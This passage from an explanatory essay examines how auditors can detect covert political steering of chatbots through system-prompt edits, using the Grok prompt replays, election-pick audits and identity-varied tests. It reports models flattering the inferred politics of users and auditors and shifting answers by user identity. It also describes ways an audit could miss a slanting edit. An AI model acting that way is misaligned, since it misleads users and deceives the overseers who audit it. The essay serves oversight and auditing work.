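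The argument is conceptual, and Camargo says it offers no evidence that any major company secretly steers its models. Camargo also says that an auditor who can see more than the model's answers can often narrow down the cause. Open weights, published documentation or a reference copy of the system would each help. The most direct approach is to change one part of the system and hold the rest fixed.

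In September 2025, The New York Times tested how different system prompts affected Grok's political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at various times. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that the test produced thousands of responses.

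One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the prompt of July 6, which included an instruction to make politically incorrect claims, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between those dates, Musk publicly promised to fix an answer that attributed deadlier violence to the right.

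By July 11, the updates had shifted answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the same split. The Decoder reports only that the social answers "still leaned left", which could be true even if they had not moved.

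The number of questions that shifted each way is weaker evidence of a real effect than it sounds. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, flipping a coin for each of the 35 would produce at least 21 moves to the right about 16% of the time. The repeated sampling, clear reversals such as the one about violence, and the difference between economic and social questions are stronger evidence. The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

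This analysis is the best evidence from a real product that prompt edits can shift political answers on the subjects users ask about. But xAI had authorized and published the edits, so the analysis does not test whether an auditor could find a secret one. The reporters could replay the old prompts only because xAI had started publishing them after the May incident. A replay also tests only the published text, so it would miss instructions that reached the live bot by another route, as the appended ones did on July 7.

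Some users suspected a change without an audit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that by July 8 users were already accusing Grok of a renewed tilt to the right. The Times could add how many answers had moved, on which subjects and in which direction, including a leftward movement that the users' complaints gave no reason to expect.

In a more recent audit, from October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%.

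When the researchers turned off Grok's web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). This suggests that Grok's picks depended heavily on the search, but it doesn't explain why the search favored those sources. Begeek adds that the researchers noticed extra, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests, which may or may not have influenced the search. The audit also cannot show that anyone changed anything, because it has no earlier answers to the same questions.

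### Different answers for different people

OpenAI objected that the developer interface Convovo tested does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT avoids this objection because its participants used their own accounts. CITP Blog reports that they lived in five states with Senate races and asked their questions in the four days before the election. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side). Such an audit can test ChatGPT with the prompt that users actually get, but recruiting people takes far more work than sending requests to an API, and a repeat audit would need comparable participants.

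Systems that behave very differently can have the same average on such ratings. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of three systems that all average 5 on a ten-point scale of support for legal abortion. The first refuses to take a position, and the auditor records each refusal as a 5. The second gives everyone a balanced answer. The third tells liberals that abortion should be legal and conservatives that it should not. An edit could turn the second system into the third without changing the average.

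To see how answers varied by user, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political view in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. An auditor who posed as a liberal would have seen it decline to take a position almost every time.

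Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. The newer version no longer adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones, while its average position stayed flat. The two are different models, so training could explain the change as easily as a prompt. But an insider's edit could produce the same pattern, and an auditor who tracked only the average would miss it. An auditor using Prompt Detective might miss it too if they always posed as the same kind of user.

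*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models treat the standard wording of political tests as a clue about who is asking, even when no identity is stated. When asked what answer someone using that wording would want, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. Their apparent lean to the left collapsed, and in several cases reversed, when the user was explicitly conservative.

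This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to state a model's true political position. It matters less for detecting an edit, because the same questions carry the same clues before and after the edit, so their effect should largely cancel out. The auditor could still miss an edit that mainly affects users unlike the one the auditor's questions suggest. Varying the user's identity would reduce that risk but require more answers. With five identities, the auditor needs about 3,900 answers instead of 780 to detect a 10-point shift in any one of them. Timoneda's 50 conversations per group would reliably reveal only shifts of about 27 points or more if the auditor counted one answer from each conversation.

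### Reading the prompt itself

A colleague with access to the prompt can avoid most of these difficulties by running the old and new prompts on the same model in one afternoon, which removes the need for an old baseline. If the answers differ by more than chance, the edit is the cause. At $12 per million tokens of output, the price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, 780 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $5. Someone still has to choose the right questions and judge whether the difference is a slant or an improvement.

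Colleagues who only read the prompt text are less able to detect manipulation. Blatant orders such as the February 2025 instruction stand out, but a sentence that resembles ordinary guidance may pass review. In the Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce, the instruction to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints are biased comes right after a request for sources representing all sides. A reviewer could approve the whole line because the request for sources seems reasonable.

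Kröger and Barkett used this prompt, which also contained the instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as the neutral baseline in their Grok experiment. That choice was sound, since the experiment only needed an unaltered prompt to compare with an altered one. But the Times found that prompts with similar instructions had moved many of Grok's answers to the right. The same text can therefore serve as neutral in one study and as a source of slant in another. Someone has to run the prompt to resolve the disagreement, because reading it more carefully would not.

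Outsiders also have to establish that they are reading the prompt in use, which may differ from a published one. Getting a chatbot to recite its prompt can miss versions that only some users receive, and a model may unpredictably disclose or resist an instruction.

Camargo proposes a technical remedy called attestation. The company would run the model on protected hardware that issues a signed record of which model, instructions and settings were in use at a given time. Each later change would go into a log that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. To keep the prompt secret from the public, the company could publish only a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and let approved auditors read the full version.

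Such a log would make it much harder for an employee to change the prompt without leaving a record. It would also give auditors the date of every change, so they could compare answers from just before and after it. But a company could truthfully attest to a slanted prompt, and an approved auditor would be reading the same mildly worded sentence that a colleague had already let through.
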